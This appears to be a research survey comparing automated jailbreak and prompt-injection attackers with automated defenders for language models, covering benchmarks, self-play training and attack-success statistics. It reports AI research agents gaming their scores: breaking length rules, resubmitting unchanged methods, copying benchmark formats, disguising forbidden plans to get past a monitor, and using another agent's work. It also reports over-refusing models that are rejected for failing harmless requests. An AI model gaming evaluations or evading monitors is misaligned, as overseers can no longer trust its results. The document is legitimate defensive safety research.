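Mao and colleagues also used their explanations to make patches that removed the conditions the attacks relied on. On one benchmark, these patches lowered the attack success rate by 41 points, about 14 points more than the best general defense did. A defender who knows why an attack worked can fix more than the one input that was used. The patches' practical value depends on whether they would still work against a second round of the same search.

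### Agents that train defenses

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the closest defensive counterpart to *Claudini*. Working through Anthropic's fellowship program, the researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in small open-weight models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

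Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. A round went as follows:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then wrote a short description of a new training method.
2. Monitoring models checked the code against the description and the rules. The rules forbade using benchmark data or having a larger model write the training data.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
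4. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed, which Chen and colleagues call the headroom, and then took the geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad S = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}.$$

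If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If the model doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't score well by fixing only the easy part of the problem.

For jailbreaks, the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and the practice benchmarks covered attacks that add optimized text, use role-play or reword the request. The held-out benchmark was StrongREJECT. The agents never saw the test prompts, and their instructions didn't name the benchmark. The program also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

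In Chen and colleagues' charts, the best method closed 67% of the headroom on jailbreaks and 79% on prompt injection. Each was the best of about 150 methods, so both figures are somewhat inflated by luck. They are also easy to overrate as measures of safety. The study used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%, so closing 67% of the headroom on one of them would leave between 3% and 31% of its test attacks still working.

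The gains carried over to several tests the agents hadn't optimized for. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. It also helped on larger models, 1.8 times the size for jailbreaks. The researchers ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model plays an adversarial user for up to five turns and another rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 and the model trained with the best method scored 2.1.

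People did worse than the agents on the same task. The 28 researchers recruited for the study had each published on one of the failures, and they had up to eight hours per idea. Their best jailbreak idea closed 10% of the headroom, and the agents surpassed that result after 14.5 hours. The comparison is loose because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the score, while the people submitted each idea once and got no feedback.

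The five defending agents waited longer for a score than the attacking agents in *Claudini*, but they still produced about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, or at most 1.6 agent-hours per method. They also relied on earlier work, and most of their jailbreak defenses combined ordinary safety training with a published technique for editing the part of a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse. Giving each agent a different human idea to start from made the early attempts more varied, but that variety disappeared after about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

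The capability check allowed some loss of usefulness. The trained models scored lower on following instructions for all ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Even those drops passed the check because they were within the margin of error for 200 test prompts.

### When the agents optimize one benchmark

Combining several benchmarks was essential. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a team optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

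In a larger repeat of the jailbreak test, each of three eight-agent teams optimized a different benchmark. The table shows how much of the headroom the typical agent's best method closed on its own team's benchmark.

| Benchmark the team optimized | Headroom closed on that benchmark |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Almost none of this carried over to refusal tests that a team hadn't optimized for. When the researchers ran each team's winning method on those tests, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT, the benchmark on which the agents did best here, was the held-out test in the main study. A high score on it is therefore much more informative if the agents haven't optimized for it.

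A model can also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. The researchers rejected methods that made the model turn down too many harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, the rejected methods had closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests; the required minimum was 58%.

The same trade-off appeared in week-long runs on two larger open models, where twelve agents worked on ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once. On the 32-billion-weight model, the program rejected 73 of 340 submissions, 69 of them for refusing too much. The table compares the best accepted submission with the highest-scoring rejected one on three of the ten behaviors.

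| Behavior | Headroom closed, best accepted | Headroom closed, best rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful acts | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |

Of the ten behaviors, the accepted model improved least on helping with harmful acts, the one closest to what a jailbreaker wants. Seven days of search did not turn up a way to reduce this behavior much without making the model refuse more harmless requests, though a longer search might.

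### How the agents gamed their scores

Reward hacking occurred in the research on both sides. In one *Claudini* run, the agent seems to have stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the added text longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and began each search from the best result of the last one. The loss on the practice target fell sharply, but the algorithms did no better on held-out targets.

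GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. The random-target task allowed an input longer than the target, so the agent could place the target itself in the input. Its loss of 0.04 on held-out targets was the lowest of any agent. The loophole also worked on the held-out targets, so the problem appeared only on a different task, attacking Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the shortcut version did worse than the tuned baselines. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent noticed a second agent using the same GPUs, looked up its solutions and tried to build on them, and the researchers had to step in.

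In the defense study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would improve its score. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model (some cases fell into more than one group). Only a lucky resubmission reached the top three, and none of the flagged methods became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where some openly described the trick. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection could do more damage.

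An AI agent that games its evaluation does more harm to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker finds out that an algorithm only looked good as soon as it fails on a real model, while a defender can deploy a model that only looks safe and may not find out until someone breaks it.

### A defender that writes its own test

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that needs only one example of bad behavior to start. It guesses what made the example work, writes variations on it and checks which of them also make the model misbehave. It also writes harmless look-alikes so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything with the same form. It then trains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary conversations, adjusting the mixture and the training settings over 30 rounds.

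The researchers used A3 to defend Qwen-2.5-7B against nested jailbreaks, which combine several simple jailbreaking techniques in one prompt. The goal was a failure rate below 5% with at most a one-point loss on capability tests. They report that A3 clearly reduced the failure rate, but they show its jailbreak results only in a chart. The model still failed on 12.7% of the held-out jailbreaks after training with a simpler method, which generated many prompts once and used the most effective tenth.

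For its held-out test, A3 set aside some of the attack categories it had generated, choosing those that differed most from the rest. This is harder than testing on more of the same, but the training and test attacks still came from a single system. For sycophancy, the team also used an outside benchmark. The trained model failed on 5.3% of A3's held-out cases and 42.0% of the outside benchmark, where the untrained model had failed on 68.0%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, so the gap between 5.3% and 42.0% is only suggestive. The team reported no outside benchmark for jailbreaks.

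*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes another way to keep a defense current, in which an agent regularly searches for new papers on jailbreaks and updates its defense from what it finds. Such a defense can keep up with attacks only after they are published. To test it against attackers who adapt, the researchers added five standard prompt-injection patterns to the jailbreaks in their dataset. These patterns did not change in response to the defense, so this was another fixed test.

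### Why a held-out benchmark is weaker evidence than an adaptive attack

A held-out benchmark tests whether training only taught the model to recognize the practice attacks. If it had, the model would do badly on attacks from elsewhere, so a good score is real evidence that it learned something more general. But the benchmark measures average performance on known attacks, while an attacker searches for the worst case.

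Suppose there are ten families of attack, and a trained model resists nine of them completely. If the held-out benchmark covers one family picked at random, the model gets a perfect score nine times out of ten. An attacker who can try all ten families and learns whether each attempt worked breaks the model every time.

Results on real defenses follow the same pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated benchmark that adapts its prompt injections to the defense, tested ten defenses. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, five of them kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attack regained some success against all of these except Progent, which works through the software around the model.

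A model can also do well against adaptive attackers. *AutoPI* (2026) tested four of them against Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model trained to resist prompt injection, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios. Unlike a fixed benchmark, each attacker could search for the model's weak points, though a stronger one might succeed more often.

Chen and colleagues report no comparable test of their trained models. The Petri audit came closest, because a language model invented new attack framings and could react to the target's replies. But the auditor had at most five turns per conversation, didn't carry lessons from one conversation to the next, and didn't keep searching until something worked. The 67% and 79% therefore show that agents can quickly make a model more resistant to known kinds of attack, but not how long the improved models would hold out against the attacking agents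 in *Claudini*.

A held-out test is stronger evidence for an attack than for a defense. The classifier in *Claudini* didn't change between the practice request and the 40 test requests. An attacker who has downloaded it faces the same problem of getting new requests past an unchanged classifier. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it after seeing the attack, and the 80% result would then apply to a model no longer in use. *Claudini* proposes making attacks produced by autoresearch the minimum test for any new defense. The models from the defense study would be easy to test this way because they are small and the researchers have their weights.

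The table sets the main experiments side by side. The times for *Claudini* are estimates from its compute budgets.

| Experiment | Score the agents optimized | Time per trial | Held-out test | Result | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini*, safeguard classifier | Token-forcing loss on one request | Probably seconds to minutes | 40 other requests | 80% got past the classifier (best earlier method 47.5%) | The model behind the classifier; attackers without the weights |
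| *Claudini*, random targets | Token-forcing loss on five random strings | Probably minutes | New strings, two new models, and prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign-70B | 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B (best tuned baseline 82%) | Realistic attack goals; attackers without the weights |
| Chen and colleagues, jailbreaks | Geometric mean over three kinds of jailbreak | 30 minutes of training, plus scoring | StrongREJECT, Petri audits and a larger model | 67% of headroom closed | An attacker that searches against the trained model |
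| Chen and colleagues, prompt injection | Geometric mean over three practice benchmarks | 30 minutes of training, plus scoring | InjecAgent (agents that use tools), Petri audits and a larger model | 79% of headroom closed | An attacker that searches against the trained model |
| A3, nested jailbreaks | Failures and wrong refusals on prompts it wrote itself | One training run, plus scoring | Attack categories that the agent set aside | Lower failure rate than the untrained model | Jailbreaks from any outside source; adaptive attackers |

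## Does the difference in feedback explain the attackers' lead?

Attackers broke most published defenses in 2025, and quick feedback on their attempts helped. But they have several other advantages that could explain their lead, and human attackers were already ahead before automated search worked well.

### How much of the lead comes from automation?

The difference in feedback explained very little of the attackers' lead in late 2025. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human contest entrants collectively did better than the search program, so attackers would have led without any automation. The entrants submitted one attempt at a time but learned immediately whether it had worked. Their success shows that attackers didn't need a machine's speed, but leaves open whether they needed a success signal.

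Automated attackers have since improved. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. They compared it with human attacks from a public contest held at the end of 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack without testing it. It did better when it could query the target and revise, and GPT-Red did best by a wide margin.

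The comparison is imperfect because GPT-Red trained against earlier OpenAI models, which may have included GPT-5.1, while the human attacks were already months old. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider. Still, the claim that expert humans are the stronger attackers, which was fair in 2025, is now doubtful.

Targets have improved too. Kurakin and colleagues reran 80 of the AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used, against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's filters switched on. Their attacker succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. In 2025, the search program had beaten an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, mostly within 25 queries. The budgets, attackers and filters all differ, so the drop is only a rough indication of improvement. Without the filters, Gemini 3.6 Flash also did very badly when the injected goal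 was harmless, so it isn't robust in general.

### Five other explanations

If feedback explains the lead, an attack should get stronger when the attacker receives a richer signal and nothing else changes. A defender who gets an equally good verdict should also catch up. Each of the other explanations makes a prediction of its own:

- **The attacker moves second.** The defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. If this is what matters, the advantage belongs to whoever acted last, so it should change hands when an old attack meets a newer model.
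- **One success is enough.** An attacker should then lead even with a program that learns nothing from its failures, and the lead should grow with the number of attempts.
- **Defenses must stay useful.** A defender who may refuse as much as it likes should be able to stop every attack. The lead should widen as the limit on wrong refusals gets tighter.
- **The attacking model is more capable than its target.** The lead should shrink or reverse when the target is the more capable model, whatever feedback each side has.
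- **Defense papers used weak tests.** Reported robustness should collapse when someone retests it properly, while defenses built against strong attackers should lose much less.

These explanations overlap with the one about feedback. An attacker learns more from one verdict than a defender does, partly because the attacker needs only one success, and better judges or computers would not remove that part of the difference. Verdicts can still vary in speed, detail and the resources they require, and the comparisons below are mostly about that variation.

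### Image classifiers, where both sides share the score

Researchers have attacked image classifiers for over a decade by making small changes to images that lead to a wrong label. Both sides can compute the classifier's loss and gradient exactly, and they need no judge model because each test image has a known label. They also agree on which changes count. In the most common test, which uses small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the attacker may shift each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

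RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Where someone has found a stronger attack on a particular classifier, it lists the lower figure. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Earliest listed adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
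| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best overall, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, the top classifier on RobustBench labels 75.22% of unaltered images correctly, and 42.66% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also ranks these two classifiers first, each on its own dataset.

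So a shared, exact score hasn't removed the attackers' lead, even for tiny images and tiny changes to them. The best CIFAR-10 classifier needed 300 million synthetic training images, while the dataset itself has only 50,000. That fits the result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can take far more data than ordinary learning. Progress has also slowed, from a gain of 22 points between 2018 and 2020 to 8 points in the next four years. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. Researchers may have reached a limit or moved on to language models.

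Defenders have still made real gains, raising accuracy under attack from zero to almost three quarters, and that accuracy has held up against public attacks. By contrast, most of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested lost nearly all their effectiveness. A defender who can compute the attacker's score and knows which changes are allowed can run the attack during training and measure the remaining accuracy. Jailbreakers have no agreed limit on what they may change, so this comparison can't separate the effect of good feedback from the effect of a small, fixed set of attacks.

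Attackers benefit from moving second even here. MeanSparse, a technique that modifies a classifier after training, seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28% on the standard test. An attack adapted to MeanSparse cut that to 73.10%, below the accuracy without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with the leading CIFAR-100 classifier and with another CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% on the standard test and fell to 68.94% under an adapted attack.

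One entry from 2020 has a guarantee that defenders usually lack. Its developers proved that, for 32.24% of test images, no allowed change can produce a wrong label. The strongest known attack leaves it 32.64% accurate, so a better attack could lower its accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is too few for practical use.

The top entry appears to lose much less ordinary accuracy, scoring about one point below the undefended classifier. This comparison understates the loss because the undefended classifier is a smaller network trained without the extra images. VanillaBench therefore compares robust models with the most accurate ordinary ones.

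### Software, where a test can check the repair

In software security, a defender can check a repair almost as directly as an attacker can check a break-in. The defender can rerun the input that triggered the flaw to see whether the patch stops it, and run the program's own tests to see whether the program still works.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defense research agency DARPA, tried this at scale. Teams built systems that, without human help, searched widely used open-source programs for flaws planted by the organizers and wrote patches. In the final in August 2025, the systems together found 54 planted flaws, a large majority of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws.

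Fixing therefore kept up with finding fairly well, at about 80%, as the feedback explanation predicts when both jobs have an automatic check. This is the best evidence from outside AI safety that automation can help defenders nearly as much as attackers. The defenders had other advantages too. They had the source code and could search it before any attacker did. A programmer who understands a flaw can also often remove it for every possible input, while training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

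A patch can also pass a test by blocking the known trigger while leaving the underlying mistake in place. The systems missed some planted flaws, and an attacker needs only one. Even with good feedback on repairs, the defender doesn't know how many flaws remain.

Nasr and colleagues say that the best attacks in computer security still come mainly from human ingenuity, except where the attack is a simple search, such as guessing passwords or feeding a program masses of random inputs. Against image classifiers, algorithms that need little computation beat any human. They place language models in between in 2025, when automated attacks worked but were slow and unreliable. This ordering matches how clear a score the attacker gets in each field. But it concerns whether people or machines do the attacking, and attackers can be ahead of defenders in either case.

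### Attackers and targets of different ability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence on capability in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They ran four jailbreak methods, including PAIR, on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with 50 HarmBench requests per pair. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that a refusal to take part wouldn't look like a lack of skill. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test.

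More capable models were better attackers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. They were also harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap between an attacker that scores $a$ and a target that scores $t$ as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the typical target in their data follows

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

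An attacker that scores 50% should break a target that scores 70% on about 9% of requests. If the two swap roles, the figure is about 66%, and if their scores are equal, it is 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how a human attacker would do against future models, by treating the person as a model that scores 89.8%. The forecast is about 11% success against a target that scores 95%. They acknowledge that this is a shaky way to represent people, who carry a trick learned on one request over to the next. The failure of public-contest attacks on recent Gemini models is weak evidence for the predicted decline, because these were old attacks replayed on new models. The result therefore depends more on who moved last than on how skilled people are.

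Other studies also find that capability helps attackers. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that reasoning models could jailbreak other models over several turns of conversation with no preparation beyond a system prompt. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success tracked scores on social-science questions more closely than scores on science and engineering, and suggested that persuasion is part of the skill of jailbreaking.

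Later results from Google DeepMind show that the capability gap is only part of the explanation. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted 150 prompt-injection attempts, for four attackers in order of general capability.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
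| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% |

Stronger attackers did better against every target, though most of the difference comes from Argon. When each Gemini model attacked itself, so attacker and target were equally strong, resistance was 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%. If the gap in strength decided the outcome, those four numbers would be about the same. Something in how Google trained the later models made them harder to divert.

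GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, is an even clearer exception. Gemini 3.8 Flash diverted it in 93% of scenarios, despite scoring 22.3% to GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, four early Llama models were exceptions in the other direction, as they resisted far more capable attackers. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and one of the others seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

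*ACEA* (2026), a test arena that matches attacking programs with defensive ones, gives a smaller example. Against the same weak defense, the same attacker never succeeded with one target model but succeeded 70% of the time with another. The paper concludes that the target's training mattered more than anything else varied in the tests, although the 70% figure is based on only 30 rounds.

### Does a better signal make a better attacker?

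The cleanest way to test the feedback explanation is to change the signal and keep everything else the same. Several experiments come close.

Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge model that scored each attempt. More capable judges gave more accurate scores, but the share of requests broken within 25 attempts hardly changed. The better judges only helped pick out the best attempt afterward. This is fairly strong evidence that the quality of the judge doesn't matter much in a short search. The attacker could always read the target's replies, so the result doesn't show that feedback is useless.

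Wallace and colleagues compared two attackers given the same number of queries. One made independent attempts, while the other revised its attack after seeing what the target did and a judge's feedback on each attempt. The second attacker broke more cases, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Kurakin and colleagues compared attacks with the target's reasoning visible to the attacker and with it hidden. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, resistance at 150 attempts was 73% with the reasoning hidden and 61% with it visible. Making the reasoning visible lowered resistance from 100% to 92% for Argon, and by only 2 points for the two weaker targets.

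GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, so the two should have similar general ability. In a test with ten data-theft scenarios, both made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training on the success signal evidently gave GPT-Red an advantage that general capability alone didn't, though the training took enormous resources.

The table collects the main evidence on each explanation, including results from the earlier experiments.

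| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback differs | Attackers that saw each result and revised beat attackers that made independent attempts (Wallace and colleagues) | Attackers still lead on images, where both sides share the loss (RobustBench); better judges didn't help PAIR break more requests (Panfilov and colleagues) |
| The attacker moves second | Old attacks fail on new models; adapted attacks erased the gains from MeanSparse | Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66% of scenarios although the attacker came last (Kurakin and colleagues) |
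| One success is enough | Random variations broke 78% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 10,000 attempts (Hughes and colleagues) | The searches by Nasr and colleagues mostly stopped improving after 100–200 queries |
| Defenses must stay useful | Methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too much closed 95% of the headroom on StrongREJECT, and accepted ones 43% | PIGuard nearly halved an agent's usefulness and still let through 71% of searches |
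| The attacking model is more capable | Success rises with the attacker's lead in capability (Panfilov and colleagues) | Weaker attackers easily divert GLM-5.3; early Llama models resisted stronger ones |
| Weak tests | Most of the twelve defenses went from near-zero reported success rates to over 90% | Classifiers that have faced strong public tests for years still lose about a fifth of the images they get right |

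Weak tests explain why the attackers' lead was a surprise better than they explain the lead itself. They are also partly a feedback problem that defenders caused, since the developers of those twelve defenses could have run adaptive attacks before publishing.

Two facts best explain the attackers' lead: they move after the defender, and they need only one success. Both hold for images, software and language models, and attackers keep some advantage in all three. The contest exists only because defenders must keep their systems useful and so can't block every input. An attacker's capability greatly changes the odds, but a defender can offset it with training.

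### Sole cause, one cause, or only a matter of speed?

The claim about feedback can mean three things. One is that the difference in feedback is the only reason attackers lead, and the evidence is strongly against this. Human attackers with slow feedback beat every defense they attacked in 2025, and attackers still have an edge against image classifiers, even though both sides can compute the loss.

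A more modest claim, which has considerable support, is that feedback affects how fast attack research moves but not who wins. Automation took over early in attacks on image classifiers, where the score was exact, and more slowly in attacks on language models. The research agents on both sides, in *Claudini* and in the study by Chen and colleagues, got their scores within minutes or hours and soon outperformed earlier human work. If an attacker has unlimited time and computing power, as Nasr and colleagues assume, a better signal only brings the same success sooner.

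Real attackers face limits, so their speed can determine whether they succeed. If a provider closes an account after 200 attempts, an attacker who needs 5,000 will fail, but one who learns enough from each reply to need only 100 can succeed. GPT-5.5's results on the hard scenarios support this, since spending more on the untrained attacker brought no further successes in that test.

The evidence moderately favors the remaining claim, that feedback is one cause among several. It is strongest for attackers, whose success rates rose with a richer signal in experiments that changed little else, though the effect was sometimes small and swapping the judges had none. The evidence that better feedback would let defenders catch up is weaker. It comes mostly from image classifiers, where defenders also have a fixed set of allowed changes to guard against, and from software, where programmers can also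 remove a flaw for good.

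## Can defenders train on the attackers' success signal?

A defender can run its own attacker and train on the attacks it finds. Adversarial training with fresh attacks already does part of this, but the attack program usually stays the same throughout. In co-evolution, the attacker improves too, and both sides can learn from the same judge's verdicts. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks and defenses that adapt to each other's current state instead of to a fixed environment.

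### One verdict, two rewards

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single language model play both attacker and defender, which makes their method, Self-RedTeam, a form of self-play. A round of training goes like this:

1. The program picks a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites it. A harmful request should become less conspicuous and keep its aim. A harmless one should look suspicious and stay harmless.
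3. In the defender's role, the model answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.
5. The program turns these labels into a reward for each role and updates the model.

The defender's reward has one part for giving a harmless response and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1, the rewards are:

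| Rewritten prompt | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Half of the requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything averages +1, compared with +2 for getting every case right and 0 for answering everything. The harmless requests therefore weaken the incentive to refuse but don't remove it.

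This training takes little compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, a full run lasted about three and a half hours on four GPUs, the same as training the defender alone on fixed attacks. Generating GCG attacks for 1,000 requests would take roughly a hundred times as many GPU-hours.

### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues write the game as

$$\min_{A}\;\max_{D}\;V(A,D),\qquad V(A,D)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

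The attacker $A$ writes a prompt $x$, and the defender $D$ writes a response $y$. The judge gives the response a score $r$, which is −1 if the response is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker tries to lower the average score $V(A,D)$ and the defender tries to raise it. The defender's objective includes a maximum over all inputs, which nobody can compute, so the game uses a trained attacker instead.

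At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at such an equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt. Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send only that prompt and hold the score to −1, the lowest possible. The equilibrium attacker can't be improved on, so it must already hold the score to −1.
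3. The defender could then switch to refusing everything, which scores at least 0. It can improve its own result, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that a refusal scores 0 or better and that the attacker may send any prompt. "Safe" means that the judge calls the response safe, so the theorem's value depends on the judge's accuracy. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will reach an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. Actual training adds rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the original request's intent, which are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the strategies each side may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits.

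The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses, and then the proof constrains only the average score. For example, it doesn't rule out a defender that answers some prompt harmfully 20% of the time and otherwise earns the top score of 1, for an average of 0.6. An attacker who sends that prompt ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

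### Training covers only what the attacker finds

Self-RedTeam's training set has 26,000 requests, and the attacker rewrites a quarter of them as harmful attacks. One pass through the set produces about 6,500 attacks, while Best-of-N may make 10,000 attempts at a single request. The training also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how unusual its attacks can become.

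*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker can miss when it relies on its own ideas. Its system, EvoSafety, lets the attacker consult a library of known attack techniques before writing each attempt. With the library, the attacker broke Llama 3.1 8B on 98.5% of requests with one attempt per request. An attacker trained without the library succeeded on 47.0%. A defender facing only the weaker attacker would have had far less to learn from.

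The effect also appears in tests of Self-RedTeam's finished defender, which had trained against single prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the training cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

### How co-evolution fails

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on one method, as RL-Hammer did. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of how much their meanings differ. The attacker has to vary its attacks against an improving defender because an attack stops earning reward once the defender learns to refuse it.

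Training the defender alongside the attacker isn't always enough to keep both improving. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single attacker and a single defender tend to settle on one strategy, after which both stop learning. Its method instead trains four attackers against four defenders and, every 50 rounds, replaces the weakest model with a variant of stronger ones. In the paper's jailbreak test, a safeguard classifier trained on fixed data let 9.2% of attacks through. Co-evolving a single pair lowered that to only 8.2%, and the full method lowered it to 4.6%.

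The two sides can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a defender learns to refuse role-play attacks, and the attacker switches to encoded requests. While learning to refuse those, the defender may lose some of its resistance to role-play, and the attacker can switch back. Scores against the current opponent would suggest a close contest even though neither side was getting better.

Testing against old opponents exposes cycling. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later defenders did better against every attacker, and later attackers did better against every defender, so the results show no sign of cycling.

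Another safeguard is to keep a record of old attacks. CoDeL, a defense against prompt injection by Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, stores its attack search as a tree whose branches are the point of injection, the method and the wording. The search chooses among the branches $v$ below a point $u$ by the score

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}.$$

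Here $N_v$ and $N_u$ count attempts, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ counts successes, and $\tilde\Lambda_v$ is the average delay, scaled from 0 to 1, between the injection and the agent's first harmful step. The constant $C$ sets how much the search explores. The left-hand term favors attacks that have worked. The right-hand term grows for neglected branches, so the search eventually returns to old attacks and can find any that the defender no longer resists.

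The easiest way for a defender to avoid harm is to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activity during training. Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam had a less severe version of this problem when it lacked a private reasoning step. Its Llama model answered 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks without that step, compared with 93.6% with it.

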